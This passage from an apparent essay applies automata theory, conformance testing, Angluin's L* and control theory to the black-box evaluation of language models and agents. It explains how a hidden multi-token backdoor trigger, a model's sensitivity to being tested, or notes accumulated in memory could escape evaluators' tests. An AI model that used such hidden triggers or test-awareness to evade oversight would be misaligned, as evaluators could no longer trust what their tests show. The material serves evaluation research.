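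Suppose a language model behaves normally unless its prompt contains a particular ten-token phrase, called a trigger. A machine with only eleven states can detect that phrase. But if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible phrases, and an evaluator who tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all.

The search takes this long because the lock gives no sign of progress. If the model's output changed slightly after each correct token, an evaluator could find the tokens one at a time, in at most a million tries (100,000 for each of the ten tokens). If such a change exists, output probabilities might reveal it even when the text alone would not. The search would also be shorter if the evaluator had reason to think the phrase was ordinary English.

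Someone who already knows which phrase triggers a fault can demonstrate the fault in a single prompt, but someone who doesn't must search for the phrase. Peled and colleagues quantify this difference for the problem of finding a state in which a machine gets stuck. A tester who guesses correctly needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states plus the number of inputs, while a tester who must search systematically needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of states.

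They also call combination locks "rather pathological". When a machine's next states and outputs are chosen at random, its states are usually only a few steps apart, and short inputs can distinguish them. Peled and colleagues show that, for almost all such machines, a test of polynomial length finds any error. This is reassuring about accidental faults to the extent that they resemble random ones, but not about deliberately hidden faults, because someone who wants to hide a fault would choose a combination lock.

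### Checking a machine against its specification

Moore also considered a maintenance man who already has a machine's design and wants to know only whether the machine still follows it. Engineers now call this conformance testing. They treat the implementation as a black box and compare it with a specification that gives the correct output for every input sequence.

The maintenance man has an easier job than someone who knows nothing about the box, but Theorem 2 applies to him too. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that an implementation may match the specification throughout the longest test and then depart from it. Testers therefore state which faulty machines they consider possible, and call this set the fault domain. A set of tests is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the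 tests is equivalent to the specification.

For decades the usual fault domain was the set of machines with at most a given number of states. Frederick Hennie observed in 1964 that tests for this domain grow exponentially with the number of extra states, and he called for a practical way around this. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found what is now called the W-method. For a fixed number of extra states, the number of tests it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the specification.

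*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state machine. We can picture it as a box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp that should be on exactly when the second-to-last press was a.

| State | Reached by | Lamp | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no presses | off | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | a | off | 3 | 2 |
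| 2 | ab | on | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | aa | on | 3 | 2 |

The sequences in the "Reached by" column form a state cover, which takes the machine to each of its states. The tester also needs a characterisation set, a set of sequences that distinguishes every pair of states. Looking at the lamp, pressing a, and looking again is enough here. The lamp is off both times in state 0, off then on in state 1, on then off in state 2, and on both times in state 3.

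If the implementation may have up to k extra states, the tester begins each test by resetting the box, then applies a sequence from the state cover, up to k + 1 arbitrary presses, and a sequence from the characterisation set. With k = 0 there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which give 14 different sequences.

These tests are complete because they check every transition in any box that passes. In such a box, the four sequences in the state cover must lead to four different states, because the characterisation set gives different results after each. At most k states remain, each within k presses of one of the four. The tests use one further press to try each transition out of those states, and the characterisation set to check where it leads.

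A faulty box with five states can pass every test if the tester allows for too few states. Suppose pressing b in state 0 moves the box to a new state X, where the lamp is off, instead of leaving it in state 0. From X, a leads to state 1, as it should, but b leads to state 2, where the lamp is on. Pressing b twice from the start therefore lights the lamp, although the second-to-last press was b. This box passes all 14 tests because none of them starts with two presses of b. The tests for k = 1 include that sequence and expose the fault.

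Each extra state that the tester allows for roughly doubles the work:

| Extra states allowed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations to test | 24 | 56 | 1,016 | 32,760 | 33,554,424 |

The reason is the same as for the combination lock. A faulty implementation could use its extra states to misbehave only after one particular sequence of inputs, starting from any state in the specification, so the tester has to try every possible sequence from each state. Each additional input doubles the number of sequences for a machine with two buttons, and multiplies it by 100,000 for a model with 100,000 tokens. Allowing for a single extra state in such a model already means trying 10¹⁰ two-token sequences from every state in the cover.

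Vaandrager and Melse object that testers seldom have good reason to think the number of extra states is small, since one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose a different fault domain, in which the implementation may have many more states as long as each is within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. For example, a model that other researchers had learned of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which manages internet connections, has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the new fault domain includes implementations with up to 9,309 states.

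Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method and several of its descendants already detect every fault in this larger domain, so passing their tests had ruled out more faults than engineers realised. Three other well-known methods, designed to use fewer tests, can miss some of these faults. One of them generates five short tests for a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin. A faulty five-state machine passes all five but gives a wrong output on the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

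The result lets a tester conclude more from the tests, but their number still grows exponentially with k. It also replaces an assumption about size with the assumption that any fault lies within a few steps of familiar behaviour. A ten-token trigger can lie ten steps away, and covering that distance would again mean trying 10⁵⁰ phrases.

Testers also have to adapt these methods to non-deterministic systems. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, and to automata whose transitions carry whole-number weights. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some kinds of system, the W-method and two methods derived from it can miss faults unless the tester applies a stricter standard for when a sequence separates two states.

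### Learning a machine by asking questions

A tester without a specification has to work one out from the box's behaviour. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm for this called L*. It assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner gives an input sequence and the teacher reports the machine's output, which for our box is whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine. The teacher either confirms it is correct or gives a counterexample, a sequence for which the proposed machine and the real one produce different outputs.

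The learner keeps a table whose rows are sequences that lead to states and whose columns are sequences to try next. If two rows agree in every column, the learner provisionally treats them as the same state. For the box with buttons a and b, L* can proceed as follows:

1. The learner asks about no presses, a and b. The lamp is off each time, so the learner proposes a one-state machine whose lamp is always off.
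2. The teacher rejects it and gives the counterexample aa, after which the lamp is on.
3. The learner adds rows for a and aa. The rows for no presses and for a still look the same, but pressing a next turns the lamp on in one case and not in the other. They must be different states, so the learner adds a column for "then press a".
4. In the new column, ab behaves like none of the rows so far, so it becomes a fourth state.
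5. Every further press now leads to a row that matches one of the four states. The learner proposes a four-state machine, and the teacher confirms it.

| Sequence | Lamp | Lamp after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| no presses | off | off |
| a | off | on |
| aa | on | on |
| ab | on | off |

The rows of this table are the state cover from the W-method, and its columns are the characterisation set. To fill in these rows and the extra ones used to check where each further press leads, the learner has queried 14 sequences, the same 14 as in the tests for k = 0.

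*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) summarises Angluin's guarantee that L* always finds the smallest correct machine, in time polynomial in that machine's size and the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. L* therefore seems to avoid the exponential work, but the teacher now has to do it.

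Suppose the box contains the faulty five-state machine. It gives the same answers to all 14 membership queries as the four-state machine, so the learner proposes the four-state machine again. Only the teacher's reply to the equivalence query reveals that pressing b twice turns the lamp on. The teacher helps even more with a combination lock, because when the learner proposes a machine whose lamp never lights, the counterexample has to contain the code.

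No such teacher exists for a real black box. According to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), practitioners replace membership queries with tests, and they approximate equivalence queries by systematic testing. They often use the W-method or a related method, treating the learner's proposed machine as the specification. This brings back the assumption about extra states and the exponential amount of testing.

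Angluin suggested random testing as an easier substitute for equivalence queries. The learner draws random inputs from some probability distribution and checks whether the proposed machine gives the right answer on each. Any wrong answer is a counterexample, and if there is none after enough draws, the learner accepts the proposal. If a proposal is wrong on more than 1 per cent of draws, its chance of passing q draws is at most 0.99 to the power q. To keep the total risk of accepting such a proposal below 5 per cent, the learner can allow a risk of 2.5 per cent for the first equivalence query, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. This takes 368 draws for the first query and 437 for the second.

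The learner gives up exactness in return. Angluin explains in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) that the final machine is only "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it is wrong on a small share of inputs drawn from the same distribution. Testing to this standard would almost never reveal a ten-token trigger. If the learner draws ten-token phrases uniformly, each has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of being the trigger, so a proposed machine that never misbehaves counts as approximately correct. That is good enough for some purposes, and statistical methods can measure how good. But it depends on drawing the test inputs from the distribution that the model will meet in use, which may be different if someone who knows the trigger types it deliberately.

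### Black box checking

The tester may need to find out only whether the machine can ever do a particular bad thing, rather than identify the whole machine. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis devised black box checking for this purpose. It combines L* and conformance testing with model checking, in which a program searches a known machine for any run that violates a stated property.

The procedure assumes that the box is deterministic, that the tester knows its possible inputs and can reliably reset it, and that it has at most n states. It then repeats a cycle:

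1. L* proposes a machine on the basis of the tests so far.
2. The model checker searches the proposed machine for a forbidden run.
3. If it finds one, the tester tries that run on the real box. If the box carries it out, the tester has found a genuine error. If it doesn't, the proposal was wrong, and L* uses the failed run as a counterexample.
4. If the model checker finds no forbidden run, the tester compares the proposal with the box by the W-method, allowing for more and more states until either a difference appears or the allowance reaches n.

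The method can therefore reveal an error long before the learner has identified the whole machine. In the first systematic evaluation of the method, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) observe that most applications lose this advantage because they run the model checker only on the final proposal.

Testing time depends on whether there is an error to find. Let l be the box's true number of states in its smallest form, n the tester's estimate of that number, and p the number of inputs. If there is an error, the main part of the time is of the order of l³·pˡ, which does not depend on n. If there is none, the tester must also rule out larger machines, which takes time of the order of l³·p^(n−l+1). For the same ten-state box with two inputs, this last expression is about 2,000 when n is 10, about two million when n is 20, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ when n is 50.

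A tester with no estimate of the box's size can run the procedure for as long as time allows. Any error it finds is real. If it finds none, Peled and colleagues conclude that either the box is correct, or both its size and the length of its shortest counterexample exceed a bound that depends on how long the test ran. This is Fields's lower bound applied to a safety property. An evaluator could report the result as a statement about how complicated a hidden fault would have to be.

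### Automata learned from language models

Several groups have applied these methods to language models. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses a version of L* on transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. In *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) learn machines that produce probabilities for the next symbol. Their algorithm succeeds whenever the language model is regular, roughly meaning that its contexts fall into finitely many classes with equivalent continuations. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies a related algorithm to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, while restricting the text it can generate.

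More recent work concerns agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that L* is impractical for agents, because nobody can put thousands of queries to one operating a live user interface. Its method instead learns from two to ten recorded runs. This is called passive learning, because the learner doesn't choose the inputs.

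Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built finite-state machines from twelve public collections of agent runs. They reduced each step to an activity, such as searching, editing or running a command, and treated all points that followed the same activity as one state. The machines have only 7 to 43 states and reproduce almost all the transitions in runs not used to build them. Features computed from the machines also predict whether a run will fail, in the best case ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94 per cent of the time.

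By construction, each machine has one state per activity plus a starting state, and the researchers' lists contained 6 to 42 activities. The number of states therefore depends on how they labelled the steps, and does not show that the agents themselves are this simple. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single machine fitted the runs of four different language models perfectly, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape this structure more than the model does. They say that their method recovers a summary of the observed runs, and that such examples alone are not enough to identify the automaton that generated them.

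The procedure also discards any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only transition out of its starting state. This removes harmless digressions, but it could also remove the single occasion on which an agent deleted a database. The guarantee of convergence likewise depends on transitions not being too rare. For one coding agent, about 693 runs are enough to recover all 51 transitions with 95 per cent probability, provided that each transition appears in at least 1 per cent of runs.

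Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, studied an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, had a language model sort the commands and responses into categories, and learned a Markov chain from the result. According to the chain for one machine, an agent that had discovered a way to take full control used it immediately only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise kept exploring. Advice drawn from the chains raised a much smaller model's success rate from 5 to 28 per cent with the best of four methods.

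The chains evidently reflect something of the agent's strategy, but they describe only 20 runs. An action that the agent takes in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of appearing in none of them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues limit their finding accordingly, reporting that all the observed paths eventually led to success.

### The size bound that an architecture supplies

Moore gets around Theorem 2 by assuming a maximum number of states. A language model has such a maximum because only finitely many contexts fit into its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^500,000 possible contexts. An agent that can save files has more states, because the files also affect what it does next.

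In principle, then, a finite experiment could identify the model's behaviour by filling in all of Ashby's table, but it would require 10^500,000 prompts, which is far too many to run in practice.

Counting weights instead of contexts gives a much smaller bound. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are at most 2 to that power different models of the same design. Angluin describes a strategy that would identify one of them with at most 1.6 × 10¹³ equivalence queries, far fewer than 10^500,000. For each input, the learner proposes the answer that most of the remaining candidates would give, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. But each query requires a teacher who can find an input on which the model differs from the proposal, whenever one exists. With tests alone, the learner may eliminate only one candidate at a time, as when trying codes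 on a lock.

A tighter bound on size would help only if it were extremely tight. The lock with a ten-token code has eleven states, so to exclude it by size alone, an evaluator would need to know that the model has at most ten. Any model that can hold a conversation has vastly more, and recognising one phrase would use a tiny part of its capacity. To rule out such a trigger, an evaluator needs evidence other than size, such as how the developer trained the model or who could have tampered with it.

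## Hidden state, and tests that change the system

The W-method and L* begin every test by resetting the box. If the box can't be reset, the experimenter has to apply each input in whatever state the earlier inputs left the box, and often cannot see that state.

### Ashby's two observers

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby imagined a box with two parts, A and Z, which affect each other and share an input. Part A shows a certain behaviour, B, only when the input is α and Z is in a state called y. Z is in that state only just after the input has been μ. One observer can see the input and both parts. A colleague can see the input and A, but not Z. They might watch the box do the following, where β is some other input:

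| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | μ | α | α | β | α | μ | α |
| Z at y? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Behaviour B? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

The observer who can see Z needs only the current column to predict B, which appears whenever the input is α and Z is at y. The colleague, who cannot see Z, finds that α produces B at steps 1, 3 and 8 but not at steps 4 and 6, so the box does not look determinate. But the colleague can also look at the previous input, which was μ at steps 3 and 8 but not at steps 4 and 6. The sequence μ, α therefore predicts B as well as the state of Z does.

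Ashby pictured the two observers arguing about whether the box has a memory. The colleague insists that it does because its behaviour depends on the past, while the observer who sees Z replies that its present state explains everything. Ashby thought neither was wrong, because they were describing different systems, one that included Z and one that did not. In his view, observers use the concept of memory to fill the gap when they cannot see part of a system. He compared this to visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The visitor cannot explain the behaviour until the friend mentions that a car ran over the dog six months earlier.

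History can therefore stand in for a hidden variable, but only if the recorded inputs determine that variable. If something unrecorded can also change Z, the sequence μ, α will produce B only sometimes. The record also has to go back far enough. The colleague cannot explain why B appeared at step 1, because someone applied μ before the record began. One earlier entry would have been enough for this box, but the dog's visitor would need a record going back six months.

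A conversation with a fixed-weight language model meets these conditions if the evaluator has the full context, which serves as the model's state, so the evaluator does not need to see the activations. A customer of a public chatbot usually cannot see the start of the context, because the company's system prompt comes before the customer's first message. Whether a model treats a conversation as a test can also be a hidden variable.

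### States that no input can restore

The output g in Ashby's 17-step protocol appeared once and never returned. Ashby called a state inaccessible if no manipulation of the inputs can bring the system back to it. His example was an enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it. Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *An Elementary Object of Inquiry*, recount a similar puzzle that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch discussed with other scientists at Princeton in 1945. The Allies had supposedly captured two German boxes with labelled inputs and outputs. One had exploded when someone opened it, and the scientists had to decide what to do with the other.

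Moore's examples of machines that are not strongly connected were fuses and "infernal machines", an old name for bombs. A machine with a fuse is not strongly connected because no input at its terminals will mend the fuse once it blows. Moore's guarantee that a long enough experiment will identify a machine therefore does not apply to a machine with a fuse.

Learning can also make a state inaccessible. Once a rat has learned its way around a maze, a psychologist has no simple way to make it naive again. Ashby pointed out that psychologists get round this by using a new animal, since they usually want to know about the species rather than the individual. This works only to the extent that the animals are alike. An experimenter with one box can either study only the states that remain accessible, such as f, h and j, or look for more inputs. For example, an engineer who can replace a blown fuse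 has an extra input that makes the earlier state accessible again.

### Moore's Theorem 1

A test can destroy information even when the experimenter can return the machine to any state. Moore proved this in his Theorem 1 with a four-state machine. We can picture it as a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp that is on only in state 4.

| State | Lamp | After pressing 0 | After pressing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
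| 1 | off | state 4 (on) | state 3 (off) |
| 2 | off | state 1 (off) | state 3 (off) |
| 3 | off | state 4 (on) | state 4 (on) |
| 4 | on | state 2 (off) | state 2 (off) |

For any two of these states, some experiment can tell them apart. Pressing 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, pressing 1 separates state 3 from states 1 and 2, and the lamp alone identifies state 4.

Suppose the box is in state 1. The experimenter sees only that the lamp is off and wants to find out which state the box is in. If they press 0, the lamp comes on and the box moves to state 4, but the same would have happened from state 3, so nothing they do afterwards can show which of the two states the box started in. If they press 1 instead, the lamp stays off and the box moves to state 3, as it would have done from state 2. Whichever button they press first, they can never establish that the box started in state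 1.

The experimenter can still find out which state the box is in now. Pressing 0 once leaves the box in state 4 if the lamp goes from off to on, in state 1 if it stays off, and in state 2 if it goes from on to off. The experimenter can then predict everything the box will do next, but cannot say what it would have done if they had pressed the other button first.

An experimenter with two copies of the box in the same state can avoid this problem by pressing 0 on one copy and 1 on the other. If the boxes were in state 1, only the lamp on the copy that received 0 comes on. If they were in state 2, both lamps stay off, and if they were in state 3, both come on.

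Many machines don't have this problem. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) give an example with three states in which the same input sequence produces the output 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on the starting state, so a single run is enough to identify that state. They also mention that theorists have used Moore's result as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely physicists can know both the position and the momentum of a particle.

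### The Ashby Box

In the 1960s Ashby built a small machine that shows how confusing hidden state can be. He was then working in the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois. The machine, now called the Ashby Box, is an aluminium case with two switches and two lamps. Flipping a switch changes the lamps and also the rule that connects the switches to them.

Von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave the machine to some graduate students and asked them to figure out how it worked. They were still writing up tables at six the next morning. Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Von Foerster later said that analysing a machine of this kind was "absolutely impossible".

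The box's owners have kept its contents secret, so Fischer and Cretu built two remakes by guesswork. Two switches have four possible settings and two lamps have four possible patterns, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules for connecting them. If the box steps through a fixed series of such rules, a series of 52 gives about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵ possibilities, the closest match to von Foerster's figure. Rotary switches with 52 positions were common in telephone exchanges of the time, so Fischer and Cretu used one and wired a randomly chosen rule to each position. Every flip of an input switch moves the rotary switch on by one position.

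They found that using the remakes felt much like using the original. But the number 52 is still only inferred from a figure in an anecdote, and in the same anecdote von Foerster gave the box just four inner states. A machine with four states, four inputs and four outputs has at most 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible tables, far fewer than 10¹²⁶.

Fischer and Cretu calculate that fully predicting the 52-position remake would take almost 422 bits of information, 416 for the rules and about 6 for the current position. They conclude that without this knowledge the device remains "forever enigmatic". But an experimenter who knows the general design can obtain the 416 bits quite easily. There are 52 positions and four switch settings, so the complete table has 208 entries, and each look at the two lamps supplies one two-bit entry. The experimenter goes round the 52 positions four times, each time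 using a switch setting not yet tried at that position. After 208 readings they know the whole table and where they are in it.

The students' task was hard because they did not know what kind of machine they had. Each reading can eliminate most of the remaining possibilities, so the number of possibilities does not measure how much work the task takes. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes an algorithm for learning to control boxes of this type. But neither point establishes how hard the original box is to identify, because the rule it follows next may depend on which switch someone flips.

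The choice of inputs also affects which entries the experimenter can observe. If the experimenter flips only one switch at a time, the number of switches that are up alternates between odd and even. The position number does too, and since 52 is even, the two stay in step. Half of the 208 entries then never come up, however long the experiment lasts. To reach them, the experimenter has to flip both switches at once.

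### Controllability and observability

Before building the Ashby Box, Ashby had built a larger machine with four switches, four lamps and a plugboard. When he tried to make it produce particular outputs, he found he often had little or no control over them. Control engineers separate this problem from that of inferring the hidden state. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take its hidden state from any value to any other. It is observable if an experimenter who knows the inputs can work out the starting state from the outputs.

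For a linear system with n state variables and the matrices A, B and C introduced earlier, there is a simple test for each property:

- The system is controllable if the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n.
- The system is observable if the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns (or rows) that remain after we discard any that are combinations of the others. The columns in the controllability test are the directions in which inputs can push the state within n steps. The rows in the observability test come from the outputs. If a system with one output starts in state x and receives no input, its first n outputs are Cx, CAx and so on, which gives n equations for the n unknown numbers in x. The equations have a unique solution only if none of them is a combination of the others.

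Moore's difficulty cannot arise in a linear system. The output of such a system is the sum of a part due to the starting state and a part due to the inputs, so an experimenter who knows the system's equations can calculate the inputs' part and subtract it. The experimenter therefore learns the same amount about the starting state whichever inputs they choose. Language models are not linear, so evaluators cannot count on this.

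Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. The rest can be dangerous. Take a system with two state variables:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2·x₂(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

Here B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (0.5, 2). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. C is the row (1, 0) and CA is the row (0.5, 0), which is half of C, so the rank is only 1 and the system is not observable. The input affects x₂, but x₂ never affects the output. Suppose also that x₂ represents the strain on some component, which breaks when the strain passes 1,000. After a single input pulse of size 1, the system does this:

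| Steps after the pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (x₁) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Hidden strain (x₂) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 |

An engineer watching the output would see the system settle down. A model with only x₁ would predict every reading correctly until the component broke at step 11. More varied inputs would not help, because no input makes x₂ visible. For example, an input of 2 followed by −1 brings the output to exactly zero but leaves the strain at 3, and the strain then doubles at every step.

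Gilbert (1963) argued in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* that many stability analyses were inaccurate because engineers had relied on the transfer-function matrix. This matrix gives a linear system's outputs for any inputs when the system starts from rest, but it fully describes the system only if the system is both controllable and observable.

Tests can also miss a hidden mode because the inputs don't affect it. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, but the input u enters only the equation for x₁, and x₂ doubles at each step. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays at zero in every test. If a disturbance later sets it to 0.001, it passes 1 after ten steps and keeps growing. The engineer can then see the failure developing in the output, but could not have caused it with the inputs available during testing.

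A mode may be observable but affect the output too little for a short test to detect. In the system with the hidden strain, suppose the output also includes a thousandth of x₂. The system then passes the observability test, but on a meter that reads to two decimal places, the first three readings are still 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25. The first clear difference comes at the fifth step, when the meter reads 0.08 instead of 0.06.

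### Copying and resetting AI models

An evaluator can run different tests on a fixed-weight language model from the same state, which Moore's experimenter could not do with a single machine. Suppose a model has spent an hour on a programming task. The evaluator wants to know how it would respond if the user offered it an administrator's password, and how it would respond if the user instead told it to stop. Sending one message would change the context and might affect the response to the other. But the context is a sequence of tokens, so the evaluator can save it and add each message to a separate copy.

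Copying the model is better than taking a new animal because the copies share the same weights and history. Their answers may still differ by chance, but the evaluator can make enough copies to estimate the probabilities. Theorem 1 therefore does not prevent an evaluator from testing a fixed-weight model if the evaluator can save and restore everything that affects its output.

However, an evaluator who resets the model before every ten-step test will see only states that the model can reach in ten steps. In the linear example, the hidden strain would never get past 512. A developer who tests this way but lets customers run the system for months has tested a different range of states from the one customers will meet.

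### Agents that carry their state forward

Some agents save notes in a file and read them back in later sessions. The file is then part of the agent's state, and testing the agent can change that state. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to make a payment without authorisation. The agent refuses and saves a note that someone has been requesting unauthorised payments. The next day the evaluator words the request more persuasively, and the agent refuses again. The evaluator cannot tell whether the agent would have refused without the note. If the evaluator had tried the persuasive wording first, the same doubt would apply to the agent's response to the original wording.

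An evaluator who can copy the file can try both wordings from the same starting point, and one who can read it is like Ashby's observer who sees Z. Without either kind of access, the evaluator needs a record of every earlier session that might have left a note, including other people's sessions if they share the file. Opening a new account is like taking a new animal. The new agent starts with an empty file, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of an agent with a year of notes.

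Stored notes can also build up without any visible effect, much like the hidden strain. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens of notes after each session. Badly designed software loads all the notes into a 100,000-token context window ahead of the operator's safety instructions and cuts off whatever does not fit. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, the agent receives them in each of its first 50 sessions, but in session 51 the notes fill the window and the instructions are cut off. A ten-session test that starts with an empty file would not reveal this fault, however many times it was repeated. The developer could find it quickly by starting tests with a file saved from a heavily used agent. In Ashby's terms, loading a saved file is an extra input that makes more states accessible.

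When an agent uses tools, part of the state is outside the agent. If it sends an email or deletes a customer's records, restoring its context and notes does not undo the action. The evaluator can run the agent in a simulated environment and reset that too, but the results then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real environment. Tools also change independently of the agent. If a search engine returns different pages next week, the agent may act differently even though its weights, notes and instructions are the same. An evaluator who did not record the search results could easily mistake this for a change in the agent.

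The argument for copying depends on fixed weights, but continued training changes them. A developer who keeps the old weights can compare both versions on the same contexts, but a test result for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the change, as happened with the models that researchers trained to sound warm. If a developer trains a model on its conversations, including those with evaluators, the tests can alter the weights. An outside evaluator without a copy of the earlier weights then cannot repeat the original experiment.

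## Choosing inputs: what system identification requires of a test

An evaluator who can copy a model and restore any state still has to decide what to type into it. Ashby thought that an experimenter who knows nothing about a box might as well choose inputs by throwing a die. Control engineers face the same decision with aircraft, chemical plants and amplifiers. Since the 1950s, in a field they call system identification, they have worked out which inputs are worth applying and what the results establish.

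In *General System Identification*, Gaines says the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced the term "system identification" in 1956. Gaines suggests that Moore's paper on sequential machines led engineers to see their various measurement methods as one general problem. Zadeh later defined identifying a system as using its inputs and outputs to find an equivalent system within a specified class. Åström and Eykhoff (1970) organised their survey, *System Identification*, around this definition because the field otherwise looked "more like a bag of tricks than a unified subject".

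### The engineer's procedure

An engineer who wants to identify a system usually goes through four steps:

1. Choose a model class, for example all systems whose output is a weighted sum of the last two inputs.
2. Design an input signal, apply it and record the output.
3. Estimate the parameters, usually by finding the values that make the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded outputs as small as possible.
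4. Validate the fitted model on fresh data. If it predicts badly, change the model class or the experiment and start again.

Ashby's experimenter has no step 1. He assumes no connection between the cells of his table, so he cannot infer the eighth from the seven he has filled. An engineer assumes some connection and can then work out entries that nobody has observed.

The assumption often comes from simple physics. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* gives the example of a water heater whose input is voltage and whose output is water temperature. No linear model from voltage to temperature will work, because the heater's power depends on the square of the voltage, but an engineer who squares the input first can use a linear model. Ljung's rule is that this kind of thinking should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

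Validation is necessary because a flexible enough model class can fit anything. Gaines showed that deterministic finite-state machines fitted to a sequence of random coin tosses end up with about as many states as tosses. Such a machine reproduces the record perfectly but doesn't help predict further tosses. Ljung quotes a formula for how much worse a fitted model does on fresh data. If an engineer fits d parameters to N readings, the expected squared error on fresh data is approximately (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times the error on the original data. With 100 readings, that is about 1.2 times for 10 parameters and three times for 50.

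Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. Åström and Eykhoff describe a system whose output changes at a rate equal to the input 0.001 seconds earlier, and a model that leaves out the delay. When the engineer switches on a constant input of 1, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.001. A controller can then be added that pushes the output back towards zero by setting the input to −α times the output. If α is 1, the delay hardly matters. If α is 2,000, the controller reacts too strongly to slightly outdated readings, and the output swings more and more widely, although the model predicts a quick return to zero.

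### Persistent excitation

Some inputs cannot reveal what the engineer wants to know. Take the system

y(t) = b₁·u(t−1) + b₂·u(t−2)

where u is the input, y is the output, and b₁ and b₂ are unknown. The table compares two candidates under three repeating inputs, once the output has settled into its pattern.

| Input | Output if b₁ = 2, b₂ = −1 | Output if b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
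| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −3, −1, 3 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

A constant input reveals only the sum b₁ + b₂, which is 1 for both candidates. The alternating input separates them, with output amplitudes of 3 and 0, but reveals only the difference b₁ − b₂. A system with b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 0 would give the same output as the first candidate for this input. The last input reveals both the sum and the difference, and so determines both parameters.

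Engineers call an input persistently exciting of order n if no weighted sum of n successive inputs, with fixed weights that are not all zero, stays at zero. The constant input fails at order 2 because u(t−1) − u(t−2) is always zero, and the alternating input fails because u(t−1) + u(t−2) is always zero. To check a long signal, an engineer calculates R(k), the average product of inputs k steps apart, and puts these averages in an n × n matrix with R(i−j) in row i and column j. The input is persistently exciting of order n if the matrix is positive definite. For order 2, R(0)² − R(1)² must be greater than zero. This difference is 0 for the first two inputs in the table and 1 for the third.

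Without noise, a single pulse would be enough here, because the output would be b₁ one step later and b₂ the step after. With noise, the engineer has to average over many readings, so the input has to keep varying in an informative way. Åström and Eykhoff report that, under suitable assumptions about the noise, persistent excitation is enough for least-squares estimates to converge on the true values as the data grow.

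The required order depends on the model class. If the output also includes a term b₃·u(t−3), the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 is no longer enough, because u(t−3) always equals −u(t−1), so b₁ and b₃ affect the output only through their difference, b₁ − b₃. The parameters (2, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 1) then produce identical outputs. An engineer who wrongly assumed two parameters would get a perfect fit, even on new data from the same input pattern.

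### Structural and practical identifiability

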